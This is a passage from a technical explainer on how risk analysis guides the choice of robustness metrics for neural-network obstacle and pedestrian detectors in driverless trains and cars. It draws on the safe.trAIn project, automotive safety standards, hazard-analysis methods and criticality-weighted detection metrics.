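# Using risk analysis to choose robustness metrics for perception in trains, cars and aircraft

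## Perception in transport, and what a robustness metric is

On the driverless regional trains now in development, cameras and laser scanners record the track ahead, and neural networks search the recordings for people, fallen trees and other obstacles. When the software reports an obstacle in the train's path, the train brakes. The networks learn from example images, and they tend to perform worse when the images are poor, such as in fog, when a low sun shines into the lens, or when the lens is dirty.

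Suppose a manufacturer tests such a detector with dummies on a test track. The detector finds 97% of the dummies with dirt on the lens, 94% against a low sun, 90% in fog and 99% in clear weather. (These figures are invented.) The average is 95%, but that isn't enough to decide whether the train may run. The decision depends on how often the train meets fog on its route, what happens after a miss, and whether the testers overlooked a condition worse than these four.

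The figures for dirt, sun and fog are simple robustness metrics, which are numbers that express how well performance holds up under specified disturbances of the input. Many robustness metrics exist, and they can rank the same two detectors differently. A developer therefore needs a reason to choose one over another, and risk analysis can supply it.

Much of the published work on this question for railways comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. It had 17 partners from industry, research and testing, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn*. In Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß describe a prototype obstacle detector, a simulated test environment and a concept for proving safety. They say that a complete proof was never the aim.

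Driverless metros have run on closed lines for more than ten years, but Meller and colleagues knew of no finished product for open main lines. A successor project, AutomatedTrain, has since tested driverless running and stabling with a Mireo regional train, according to Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project*.

### Functions, conditions and risk

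A perception function is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "person on the track". A use case is one perception function doing one job in one vehicle, in a stated environment. The safe.trAIn partners worked on two use cases. One was detecting people on the track, whom the train could kill, and the other was detecting large objects, which could endanger the passengers.

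Detecting pedestrians from a car is a different use case from detecting obstacles from a train, even if developers start from the same neural network. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) gives two reasons: trains and cars have to detect obstacles at different distances, and a train's system has to determine whether an obstacle is on the train's own track. A good test result on the road is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on a railway.

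The "stated environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the designers built the system, such as routes, speeds, weather and light. DIN's *Safe.trAIn* lists a vocabulary for describing the ODD in rail, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in May 2025. The developer can also restrict the ODD instead of improving the detector. Meller and colleagues explain that a train that meets conditions outside its ODD can slow down, call for human supervision or end automatic operation. If the detector fails in dense fog, the operator can exclude dense fog from the ODD, but trains then stand still when it occurs.

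A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as a train approaching a person without braking. A detector error does not always lead to a hazard. For example, the software may miss someone on a footpath well away from the line without putting anyone in danger. Severity is how bad the harm from a hazard would be, and risk combines severity with the likelihood of that harm.

Exposure is how often a condition occurs, counted either per operating hour or per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function is needed, such as when an obstacle lies on the track ahead. The two counts can differ widely. Storms bring down trees, so they may occupy very few of a train's operating hours and still account for a large share of the occasions on which a tree blocks the line.

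### Robust against what?

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its intended level of performance "under any circumstances", as quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024). A single failure can show that a system doesn't meet this definition, but no test can confirm that it does, because a test covers only a finite number of images. Taken literally, the definition also excludes every camera, since a lens covered in mud produces no usable image.

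Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that measuring an AI system's overall robustness is generally impractical, but measuring its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions is feasible. The relevant conditions depend on the use case. For example, fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for a regional train but hardly at all for a vehicle that operates only inside a factory.

A tester has to name the performance being measured as well as the circumstances. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 defines "stability", a narrower term than robustness, as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations. A detector that reports a clear track in every image, with or without fog, would get a perfect score on a test of stability. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but underspecifies both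 what robustness means and how to assess it. They argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, because it depends on which aspects of performance one means.

A testable claim would be that the detector still finds at least a stated share of the people on the track in fog up to a stated density.

Fog is a perturbation, which means any change to the input that should not change the correct output. The person is still on the track, so "person on the track" is still the right answer. The strength of a perturbation is its intensity. (Much of the technical literature calls this "severity", which invites confusion with the severity of harm.)

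A corruption is a perturbation that arises without intent, such as drops of water on the lens. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone designs to make the system fail. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives the example of a sticker on a vehicle that leads a neural network to interpret the vehicle as empty road. The difference matters for risk analysis because a developer can use weather records to find out how often fog occurs, while the frequency of attacks depends on what attackers want and can do.

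Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in operation. Real images of people in front of trains are scarce, so developers also use computer-generated ones, and a network that does well on these may do worse on real images. A tester can measure the effect of simulated fog by comparing the same image with and without it, but to measure the effect of a distribution shift, the tester has to compare two collections of images. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the collections must then be similar in every other respect, or the comparison measures something else. Image corruption and distribution shift can also overlap. On a new, foggier route, fog corrupts each image and shifts the distribution.

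### Counting hits and misses

The basic detection measures all come from one small set of counts. Suppose the invented fog test had 200 approaches, with a dummy lying on the track in 50 of them.

| | Dummy on the track | Track clear |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a person | 45 true positives | 3 false positives |
| Detector reports nothing | 5 false negatives | 147 true negatives |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct (45 of 48, or about 94%). Recall is the share of people that the detector finds (45 of 50, or 90%). Accuracy is the share of all approaches that the detector judges correctly (192 of 200, or 96%). Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because it would rise if the testers added more approaches to a clear track, even though the detector would still miss one person in ten.

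Recall is directly linked to risk. Meller and colleagues calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the share of demands on which a safety function fails, as 1 minus recall. The detector in the example would have a PFD of 10%, ten times the project's target of 1%. The equation holds only if each case counted is one demand. Developers often calculate recall over single camera frames, which is a different quantity because a train records many frames as it approaches a person and may brake in time even if the detector misses the person in some of them.

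False positives are also a problem. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train whose neural network had to detect signals. Without additional safeguards, the network falsely detected so many stop signals that the train halted before the first of them and never reached a real one. By the study's safety measure, this train was 100% safe. Missing a real stop signal can send the train past it. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the typical safety goals for obstacle detection, along with recognizing people and dangerous objects.

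The count also depends on how close to an object's true position the tester requires a detection to be. A detector usually draws a box around what it has found, and the tester compares this with a box marking the true position. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If each box covers 4,000 pixels and they share 3,000, they cover 5,000 together, and the IoU is 0.6. A tester who requires at least 0.5 counts this report as a true positive. One who requires 0.7 counts it as a false positive and the dummy as missed. If this happens once in the fog test, the stricter threshold reduces recall from 90% to 88% for the same detector.

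IoU can also serve as the performance measure itself. One component of the safe.trAIn prototype marks every pixel that belongs to the track. Schnitzer and colleagues prefer IoU for this component because, they argue, precision and recall would need a separate calculation for each pixel. That reason is not entirely convincing, since one can calculate both from pixel totals for the whole image. A better argument is that IoU penalises missing and surplus pixels in a single number.

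However, errors with different consequences can have the same IoU. Marking 60% of the track and nothing else gives an IoU of 0.6, and so does marking the whole track plus an area two-thirds its size beside it. The system uses the marked track to work out the danger zone in front of the train, so the first error could leave an obstacle outside the zone, while the second could make the train brake for something harmless.

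### What the standards require

For cars, ISO 26262 (2018) requires developers to analyse the hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, and to rate each by severity, exposure and controllability, meaning the chance that a driver can still prevent the harm. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, including those caused by the limits of sensors and machine learning. Robustness falls largely under ISO 21448, because a camera that misses a person in fog may be working as designed. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

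ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) fills part of this gap. It addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles and describes how to develop an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. Pavlitska and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of UL 4600, which requires developers of autonomous vehicles to justify their safety claims rigorously and explicitly covers machine learning.

For railways, EN 50126 sets out a general process for specifying and demonstrating reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Citing the October 2018 edition of its first part, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) find in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the standard does not yet address the development of machine-learning models. A newer railway software standard, EN 50716 (2023), discusses AI, but Meller and colleagues read it as recommending against using AI.

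A developer cannot look up the right robustness metric in these documents. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify the safety requirements that an AI system must fulfil. The safe.trAIn partners reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources, and found too little reliable experience with most of them to recommend how to apply them at a given level of safety.

### Four decisions

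The choice therefore falls to the developer, who has to make and justify four decisions. The first is whether the test should count missed people, false alarms, misplaced boxes or some combination, given what each can lead to on this train. The second is which disturbances to test and over what range of intensities, since fog, low sun and dirt are only the first conditions that came to mind. The third is which metric to use, since it has to respond to the errors that matter under those disturbances. The fourth is how much weight to give each result. The detector in the example found 90% of the dummies in fog and 99% in clear weather, and the developer has to decide how much each figure should count when the train spends most of its hours in clear weather.

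## Which perception errors lead to harm

A detector makes an error whenever its output differs from the ground truth, the record of what was in front of the sensor. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calls every frame with such an error a misperception. Most misperceptions are harmless. A hazardous misperception is a perception error that can cause a hazard in the situation where it occurs, and it often involves more than one bad frame.

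Suppose a train travels at 100 km/h, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s², and its camera records ten frames per second. (These figures are invented too, and they ignore any delay before the brakes act.) The train needs 386 metres to stop. If a person on the track comes into view at 600 metres and the detector misses them in only the first frame, the train travels 2.8 metres further before braking and can still stop more than 200 metres short of them. If a bend hides the person until the train is 386 metres away, the train reaches them at about 8 km/h after one missed frame and at 27 km/h after ten. A metric that counts missed frames gives the single miss the same score in both cases, although it is dangerous only in the second.

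A person beside the track is a harder case. A train 386 metres away at full speed arrives in 14 seconds, and someone walking at a normal pace covers 19 metres in that time. Anyone within 19 metres of the track could therefore step onto it too late for the train to stop. A train that braked for all of them would brake for every busy platform it passes. Railways instead rely on people to stay off the track. Under that assumption, failing to detect a person on the platform is a misperception but not a hazardous one. The analyst should write the assumption down, because it is less reliable for children playing next to the line than for passengers waiting on a platform.

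If the perception system detects an obstacle that isn't there, the train brakes unnecessarily. On open track this usually delays the train by a few minutes, although hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. If there is a fire on board in a tunnel, a false detection is hazardous because it stops the train where passengers cannot easily leave, when it would usually be safer to drive on until the train is outside.

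### A hazard analysis for the train

The two use cases in safe.trAIn match its two safety objectives for perception, which are to detect people on the track and to detect heavy obstacles. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Marc Zeller of Siemens (2025) lists workers, trespassers and playing children as examples of people, and trees, rocks, cars, other trains, floods and landslides as examples of obstacles. German operating rules already oblige drivers to keep the train from harm. Zeller says detecting people is "probably needed for public acceptance" of driverless trains.

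Both objectives concern collisions, so they don't cover the false obstacle in the tunnel. An analyst has to look for such hazards separately.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) outlines a seven-step method for doing this, with a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin in mind. The researchers describe each step only briefly and have not yet tried the method on a real system, but the method is easy to apply to the invented train.

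The analyst first describes in concrete terms where and how the driverless train runs, then picks out a critical scenario. Here that could be a person on the track on a line through woodland, with the train's speed and brakes as given above.

The next step is to identify hazards from the surroundings and from what earlier systems have encountered. Hunter and colleagues use established techniques such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which analysts take each output of a system, such as "person on our track, 450 metres ahead", and ask what would follow if it were missing, late or wrong.

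| Deviation | What the detector reports | What the train does | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing | Carries on | Yes, if it lasts beyond the braking point |
| Late | The person, but only at 300 metres | Brakes too late | Yes, it reaches the person at about 47 km/h |
| Wrong place | A person on the neighbouring track | Carries on | Yes |
| Wrong type | A fallen tree on our track | Brakes | No |
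| Wrong type | A plastic bag on our track | Carries on | Yes |

Mistaking a person for a tree doesn't matter for this train, because it brakes for both, but an ordinary classification test would count "tree" and "plastic bag" as equally wrong. The analyst would then repeat the exercise for a clear track, where the deviation to examine is a false report of an obstacle.

In the third step, the analyst checks the list against experience from the existing railway, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports. In the fourth step, the analyst ranks the hazards. If the interviews revealed new ones, the analyst repeats the earlier steps. The remaining steps are to plan how the train should respond when perception fails, to compare the design with available technology, and to write down the conditions under which the train can operate safely.

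Hunter and colleagues warn that average performance can hide rare situations in which the system consistently performs poorly. A detector might find 99% of people and still miss nearly everyone who is lying down. Ranking hazards helps with such a failure only if the list of hazards includes people lying down.

The analysis also affects what testers count as a hit or a miss. According to Zeller, the safe.trAIn partners judge hits and misses against the definition of the safety function and calculate recall over a set of scenarios. For the invented train, a hit would be a report that arrives before the braking point, regardless of the results in individual frames.

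### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 provides three scales for ranking hazards in cars. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every drive, or for more than a tenth of the driving time). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten people could avoid the harm).

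The ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how strict development and testing must be. S3, E4 and C3 give level D, the strictest. One class lower on any scale gives level C, two classes lower give level B, and so on until ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street. The pedestrian could be killed (S3), and cars encounter pedestrians on almost every drive (E4). If an attentive driver would normally brake in time, an analyst might choose C2, which leads to level C. If the car has no driver, the analyst has to choose C3, which leads to level D, unless the pedestrian can be counted on to jump aside.

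A difference of one level understates what the driver contributes, because drivers also catch errors that the analysts did not foresee, and a stricter rating doesn't replace that. A train driver can do less than a car driver, because a train cannot swerve and often cannot stop within the distance the driver can see. According to Zeller, the perception system in safe.trAIn should be as good overall as a driver.

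ISO 26262 also fits perception badly because it assumes developers can specify everything a component has to do, as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. Nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply example images instead, and tests can never verify the component completely. Some of the work that Hoss and colleagues review would adapt the standard by setting the level according to the driving situation, so that perception has to meet level D when the risk is high and only level A when it is low.

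That is close to the idea of a hazardous misperception, but it rates the behaviour of a whole vehicle. A tester with a collection of images needs to know which frames to count as failures.

### From crashes to missed frames

Salay and colleagues illustrate the gap with a safety-case template by Bloomfield and colleagues. One of its sample claims is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. Another is that a neural network correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the network's accuracy affects the crash rate.

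Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), is meant to supply the missing steps. It starts from the claim that the probability of a crash caused by misperception stays below a certain bound if everything else in the vehicle works as designed. The developer divides this bound among the known hazards and keeps a remainder for hazards the analysis has missed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the remainder from crash statistics. One American list of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. However, the list describes crashes by human drivers and gives little information about mistakes that only a machine would make.

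For each hazard, the developer then defines a hazardous misperception pattern. It has two parts:

- a driving situation in which the wrong behaviour would end in a crash, such as waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic
- the sequences of perception errors that would cause this behaviour, such as missing an oncoming car for so long that the vehicle pulls out in front of it.

The probability of a crash through pattern *i* is a product of three factors:

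$$P(\text{situation}_i)\times P(\text{errors}_i \mid \text{situation}_i)\times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation}_i, \text{errors}_i)$$

The first factor is exposure to the situation. The second is how often the detector produces the dangerous sequence of errors there, which is the factor that a better detector reduces. The third is the chance that the errors end in a crash, which a cautious developer can set to 1. The developer also has to show that the list of error sequences is complete, meaning that no other misperception can cause a crash in this situation.

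Errors are more likely in some conditions, such as in heavy rain or when many objects are close together. ISCaP therefore calculates the second factor separately for each condition and weights the results by how often each condition occurs in that situation.

The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because developers usually test detectors frame by frame. For every dangerous type of error *k*, in situation *i* and condition *j*, Salay and colleagues define a "risk-aware performance metric":

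$$m_{i,j,k}=\frac{1}{|TDS_{i,j}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in TDS_{i,j}}\mathbf{1}\left[C(x)\in fMP_{i,k}(y)\right]$$

$TDS_{i,j}$ is a set of test frames from that situation and condition. Each frame consists of the sensor data $x$ and the ground truth $y$, and $C(x)$ is what the detector reports. $fMP_{i,k}(y)$ is the set of all reports that would count as the dangerous error, given what was really there. The metric is thus the share of frames that contain this error. (The published formula has the symbol for "not in" instead of "in", which would count the wrong frames. The paper's text and results fit the version shown here.)

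Salay and colleagues work through the example of a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h and detects objects with a laser scanner that delivers ten frames per second. A tracker, software that follows objects from one frame to the next, drops an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that the vehicle could hit the stopped car if its braking was interrupted for 0.48 seconds, about five frames, at the worst moment. The detector therefore has to miss the car in at least 14 frames before a crash can happen: nine for the tracker to drop it and five more without braking. The whole approach lasts at most 55 frames.

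The only dangerous error in this example is failing to detect the car directly ahead. Salay and colleagues measured how often this error occurred in KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as crowded.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
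| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, at that bound | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, though they make up only about 4% of scenes and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the crowded sample is small, so three misses in 67 frames are compatible with a much higher true rate, and the calculation uses the high end. At the observed rate of 4.5%, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 9 million. Collecting more crowded frames is probably the cheapest way to improve the result.

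Salay and colleagues assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection, and that there is an intersection every 500 metres. Their upper bound on the crash rate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, which would be far too high for a public road. The paper doesn't set a target rate. Most of its assumptions are cautious, so the true rate may be much lower.

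The formula makes one assumption that is not cautious, which is that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If all the misses in ordinary scenes came from such cars, about 5% of approaches would contain the dangerous sequence, compared with 1 in 87,000 under independence. Hunter and colleagues describe this problem, and it would affect trains too, because someone in dark clothes in front of a dark embankment is hard to see in every frame.

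### Scoring errors by their danger

ISCaP requires a separate analysis of each hazard. Criticality metrics take less work because they use a general formula to estimate how important it is to detect each object in a scene. The best known is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users collide if they keep their current speed and path. An object counts as critical if its TTC is below a threshold, which varies in the literature from one to four seconds.

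*Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) tests criticality metrics on 159 two-vehicle crash scenarios from DeepAccident, a dataset for predicting accidents. It measures the share of the 4,995 frames in which each metric rated the other vehicle as critical, and how long before the crash the metric first did so.

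| Metric | Frames rated critical | Average time before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| TTC below 1 s | 17% | 1.1 s |
| TTC below 4 s | 35% | 2.6 s |
| RSS (formal rules for safe distances) | 19% | 1.7 s |
| Time until the vehicle has to brake, below 1 s | 75% | 5.7 s |
| Time to accident (TTA), below 1.5 s | 98% | 5.7 s |
| SACRED (relevance distances for motorways) | 98% | 5.7 s |
| TTA and SACRED combined | 100% | 5.7 s |

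Applying a metric from both vehicles' points of view also helped, raising the figure for RSS from 19% to 38%. Gamerdinger and colleagues recommend combining metrics or using them in both directions.

The test has a serious weakness because it only includes vehicles that do collide. A metric that rated every object as critical would get a perfect score without separating dangerous errors from harmless ones. A high score in this table is therefore weak evidence that a metric can identify the errors that matter. TTA comes close to rating every object as critical. As printed in the paper, its formula contains the vehicles' speeds but no distance. If the mean speed in the formula equals the vehicle's own speed, TTA is below 1.5 seconds for every object, however far away, whenever the vehicle drives slower than about 49 km/h.

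The same research group has also developed complete safety scores. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), which describes an approach first presented in 2020, treats a missed object as critical if it comes within a safety distance, and lowers the score according to the harm a collision would do. A likely death reduces the collision score to 0, while a collision with almost no effect leaves it at 0.9. The metric also accounts for the effect of weather on braking, which matters for robustness because rain can make an object harder to see and also increase the distance at which the vehicle has to see it.

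Its successor is *EPSM*, an environmental perception safety metric (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). It gives each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based mainly on TTC and how close the object will pass, and multiplies this by a severity between 0 and 1, derived from accident statistics. For a pedestrian, severity depends on the person's age and the vehicle's speed. The worst error gets 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the second worst gets four times, so that many correct detections cannot cancel out one dangerous miss. EPSM also takes lane detection into account, because missing a car in the next lane matters less if the vehicle has located its own lane.

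In one test scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left until the two vehicles collided. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across the DeepAccident scenes, the average F1 score was 0.97, while the combined EPSM score averaged 0.55 and fell as low as 0.01.

These results come from simulated detectors with errors generated from statistics, so they show how the metric behaves but don't measure any real detector's performance. It is also unclear what a score of 0.55 means, and a developer can't compare it with a target such as one failure in 100 demands. Some of EPSM's rules would also need to change for trains. It treats a pedestrian as fully critical if the vehicle is within the distance the pedestrian could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. For the train in the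 earlier example, the corresponding time was 14 seconds.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) expresses the danger in physical units, with separate metrics for misses and false alarms. For a missed object, the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed at any point during the miss. For a false obstacle, the false speed reduction (FSR) is how much speed the vehicle would lose by braking for it. A third metric, which is of no use for trains, measures how sharply the vehicle would have to steer to avoid a collision.

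The braking needed for a false obstacle in a single frame is

$$a=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R-\Delta v\,t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the vehicle approaches the obstacle, $R$ is the distance and $t$ is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a false obstacle 30 metres ahead at 10 m/s would have to brake at about 1.9 m/s². FSR is the average of these values multiplied by the time the false obstacle lasts. If it lasts two seconds at this level, the FSR is 3.7 m/s, or 13 km/h. MDR uses a similar calculation but also allows for the missed object speeding up or slowing down.

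Before calculating either, Kaul and colleagues check whether a collision is possible. They work out the area that the vehicle and the object could each reach within five seconds, given limits on acceleration, and ignore the object if the areas never overlap. They applied the method to three detection systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors were below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. The results for cars in the nuScenes dataset were as follows.

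| System | False cars | Total FSR (m/s) | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT reported fewer false cars than CenterPoint, but its false cars lasted longer and so would have caused a greater loss of speed. BEVFusion was by far the best on false alarms and the worst on misses. Which system is preferable depends on which hazard matters more, and a single combined score would hide that choice. The ranking also doesn't apply generally. On the other dataset, AB3DMOT had a lower total FSR than CenterPoint, and Kaul and colleagues note that the results depend on how confident each system had to be before it reported an object.

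### How much depends on the planner and the brakes

Such metrics depend on assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. Gamerdinger and colleagues concede that the right TTC threshold depends heavily on the scenario and on the motion planner, the software that determines how the vehicle should move.

In the example of the stopped car, the dangerous sequence was 14 missed frames because the tracker dropped an object after nine. If the tracker dropped it after three, eight missed frames would be enough. With the same detector and formula, the chance of a dangerous sequence in ordinary scenes would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 34.

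Kaul and colleagues tried a stricter collision check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle instead of considering everywhere it could reach. This reduced the number of missed objects with a critical MDR on nuScenes from 2,946 to 47. Most of the difference probably comes from objects that were never in the vehicle's path. Under the original check, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were outside that path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

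Plain recall also relies on an assumption about the planner, though an implicit one. It gives every miss the same weight, which is only right if the vehicle would respond to every miss in the same way, an assumption that is nearly always false.

The developer of a particular train knows its brakes, tracker and planner, and can measure how they behave instead of guessing. ISCaP shows what to recalculate after a change. A new detector requires new measurements on the same test frames, while a new tracker changes how many missed frames count as dangerous.

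Another option is to include a real planner in the test. Hoss and colleagues describe a metric called PKL (planning Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how much a detector's errors change what a planner does. Using PKL instead of the usual benchmark metric would have significantly changed the ranking in a public detection challenge, and PKL agreed better with people's judgement of which errors are dangerous. However, the result depends on the planner used in the test.

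Trains are easier to analyze than cars in this respect. A train can only respond by braking, and a map shows where it will go, so the analysis doesn't need to consider everywhere it could steer. The main uncertainty is the braking distance, which increases when the rails are wet or covered in leaves. The developer can use the longest realistic braking distance for the route.

Cautious assumptions like these are reasonable for setting an upper bound on risk, but they can be misleading for choosing between two detectors. A collision check that counts hundreds of harmless misses as dangerous could favour a detector that is good at finding cars on the far side of the road over one that is better at finding the car ahead. Kaul and colleagues consider their comparisons informative because all three systems went through the same check, but using the same check doesn't remove the problem if one system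 makes more harmless misses than another. They recommend their metrics for finding errors to examine more closely, and advise against using them for safety certification.

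## Which disturbances of the camera image are relevant

A perturbation is relevant if it can occur in the operational design domain (ODD) and can cause a hazardous misperception. Dirt in the top corner of the windscreen, where the camera records only sky, occurs on every train but is not relevant because it cannot hide anyone on the track. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres would hide nearly everyone, but if the operator ends automatic running in such fog, it is outside the ODD and the detector never has to work in it. Testers need the first condition to avoid spending time on images that no train will ever record, and the second because they could never finish listing everything that can occur.

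How often a perturbation occurs affects how much its result should count, but it doesn't decide whether the perturbation belongs on the list.

Both conditions apply to intensity as well. By a common convention, visibility is the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast with the sky behind it. At distance $d$ in fog with visibility $V$, the share of contrast that remains is

$$0.05^{\,d/V}$$

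The invented train needs 386 metres to stop from 100 km/h. A person at that distance keeps 31% of their contrast if the visibility is 1 kilometre, 6% if it is 400 metres and 0.3% if it is 200 metres. It would be unreasonable to expect a camera to find the person in the last case, so the train has to slow to at most 72 km/h.

The fog worth testing at full speed therefore has a visibility of about 400 metres or more. *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (Hsiang and Chen, 2024) simulated fog for cars with visibilities from 200 metres down to 20. Even the thinnest of this fog is too dense for this train at 100 km/h, so a railway developer who copied the range would learn nothing about running at full speed.

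The condition about harm is harder to apply, because nobody knows before testing which disturbances will confuse a neural network. The analyst can only ask whether a failure under a given disturbance could be hazardous. The analyst should remove a disturbance from the list only for a reason that doesn't depend on the network, such as the position of the dirt in the example above.

### From the operating environment to a list

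For the safe.trAIn track detector, Schnitzer and colleagues derived six conditions from the ODD: sensor noise, adverse lighting, external factors (such as dust, droplets and lens defects), adverse weather, partial occlusion, and geometric transformations. They don't set out the steps, but an analyst could reconstruct them by following the light from its source through the air to the scene, then through the windscreen and lens to the sensor, and asking at each point what the ODD allows to vary.

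Suppose the invented line runs through woodland and a tunnel, trains run day and night all year, and the camera sits behind the windscreen.

| Condition | How it arises on this line | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The camera amplifies a weak signal at night | A person in dark clothes disappears in the grain |
| Adverse lighting | The train leaves the tunnel facing a low sun | The bright tunnel mouth hides a person just outside |
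| Dust, droplets, lens defects | Rain collects between strokes of the wiper | A drop covers a distant person, or looks like an obstacle |
| Adverse weather | Fog, rain and snow | Distant objects lose contrast, and snow covers the rails |
| Partial occlusion | Branches and masts stand beside a curve | The camera sees only part of a person |
| Geometric transformation | A knock turns the camera slightly | The system places a person on the wrong track |

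The table combines disturbances for two components, but not all of them apply to both. Snow on the rails is a serious problem for the track detector but may help a person detector, because people stand out against a white background. The developer therefore needs a separate list for each component.

The last row also shows why the analyst has to know how the system uses the image. If the neighbouring track is 4 metres away, a camera that has turned by 0.6 degrees makes a person 386 metres ahead appear a full track to the side. This is harmless if the system finds both the person and the track in the same image, because both shift together, but hazardous if it looks up the track's position on a map.

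### Prompting the analyst with guide words

Guide-word methods are meant to find disturbances that people don't yet have names for, which a list drawn from experience would miss. Analysts can apply one such method, HAZOP, to a detector's inputs as well as its outputs. In 2015, Oliver Zendel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology published CV-HAZOP, a version for computer vision. It divides the path of the image into places such as the light sources, the air, the objects, the camera and the algorithm. For each place, the analysts list the properties that can vary and combine each of them with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". They then work out what each combination would mean and how it could affect the algorithm's result.

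On the invented line, a few combinations might come out as follows.

| Place | Property | Guide word | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number | More | An oncoming train has its headlights on |
| Air | Transparency | Less | Smoke drifts across the track from an embankment fire |
| Objects | Reflection | More | Wet rails mirror a low sun |
| Camera | Exposure time | More | Images blur at night |

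Smoke is easy to forget when listing conditions such as fog, rain and snow. Blur doesn't clearly belong to any of the six conditions, and its relevance again depends on the geometry. On straight track, a distant person barely moves within the image, so blur matters mainly in curves and when the camera vibrates.

The method produces a large number of combinations, many of which are meaningless or harmless. It also can't supply knowledge that the analysts lack. Someone who has never driven a train may write "more reflection" without thinking of wet rails.

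### Removing near-duplicates

Testing every entry at every intensity takes time, and some entries may test much the same thing. Hsiang and Chen reduce the list by measuring how far training a detector on one corruption protects it against another. They first train a standard detector $S$ on clean images, and then a further detector $M_i$ for each corruption $i$, using clean images and images with that corruption. The robustness score $R_i(M)$ is detector $M$'s accuracy under corruption $i$ divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is

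$$O=\max\left(0,\ \frac12\left[\frac{R_2(M_1)-R_2(S)}{R_2(M_2)-R_2(S)}+\frac{R_1(M_2)-R_1(S)}{R_1(M_1)-R_1(S)}\right]\right)$$

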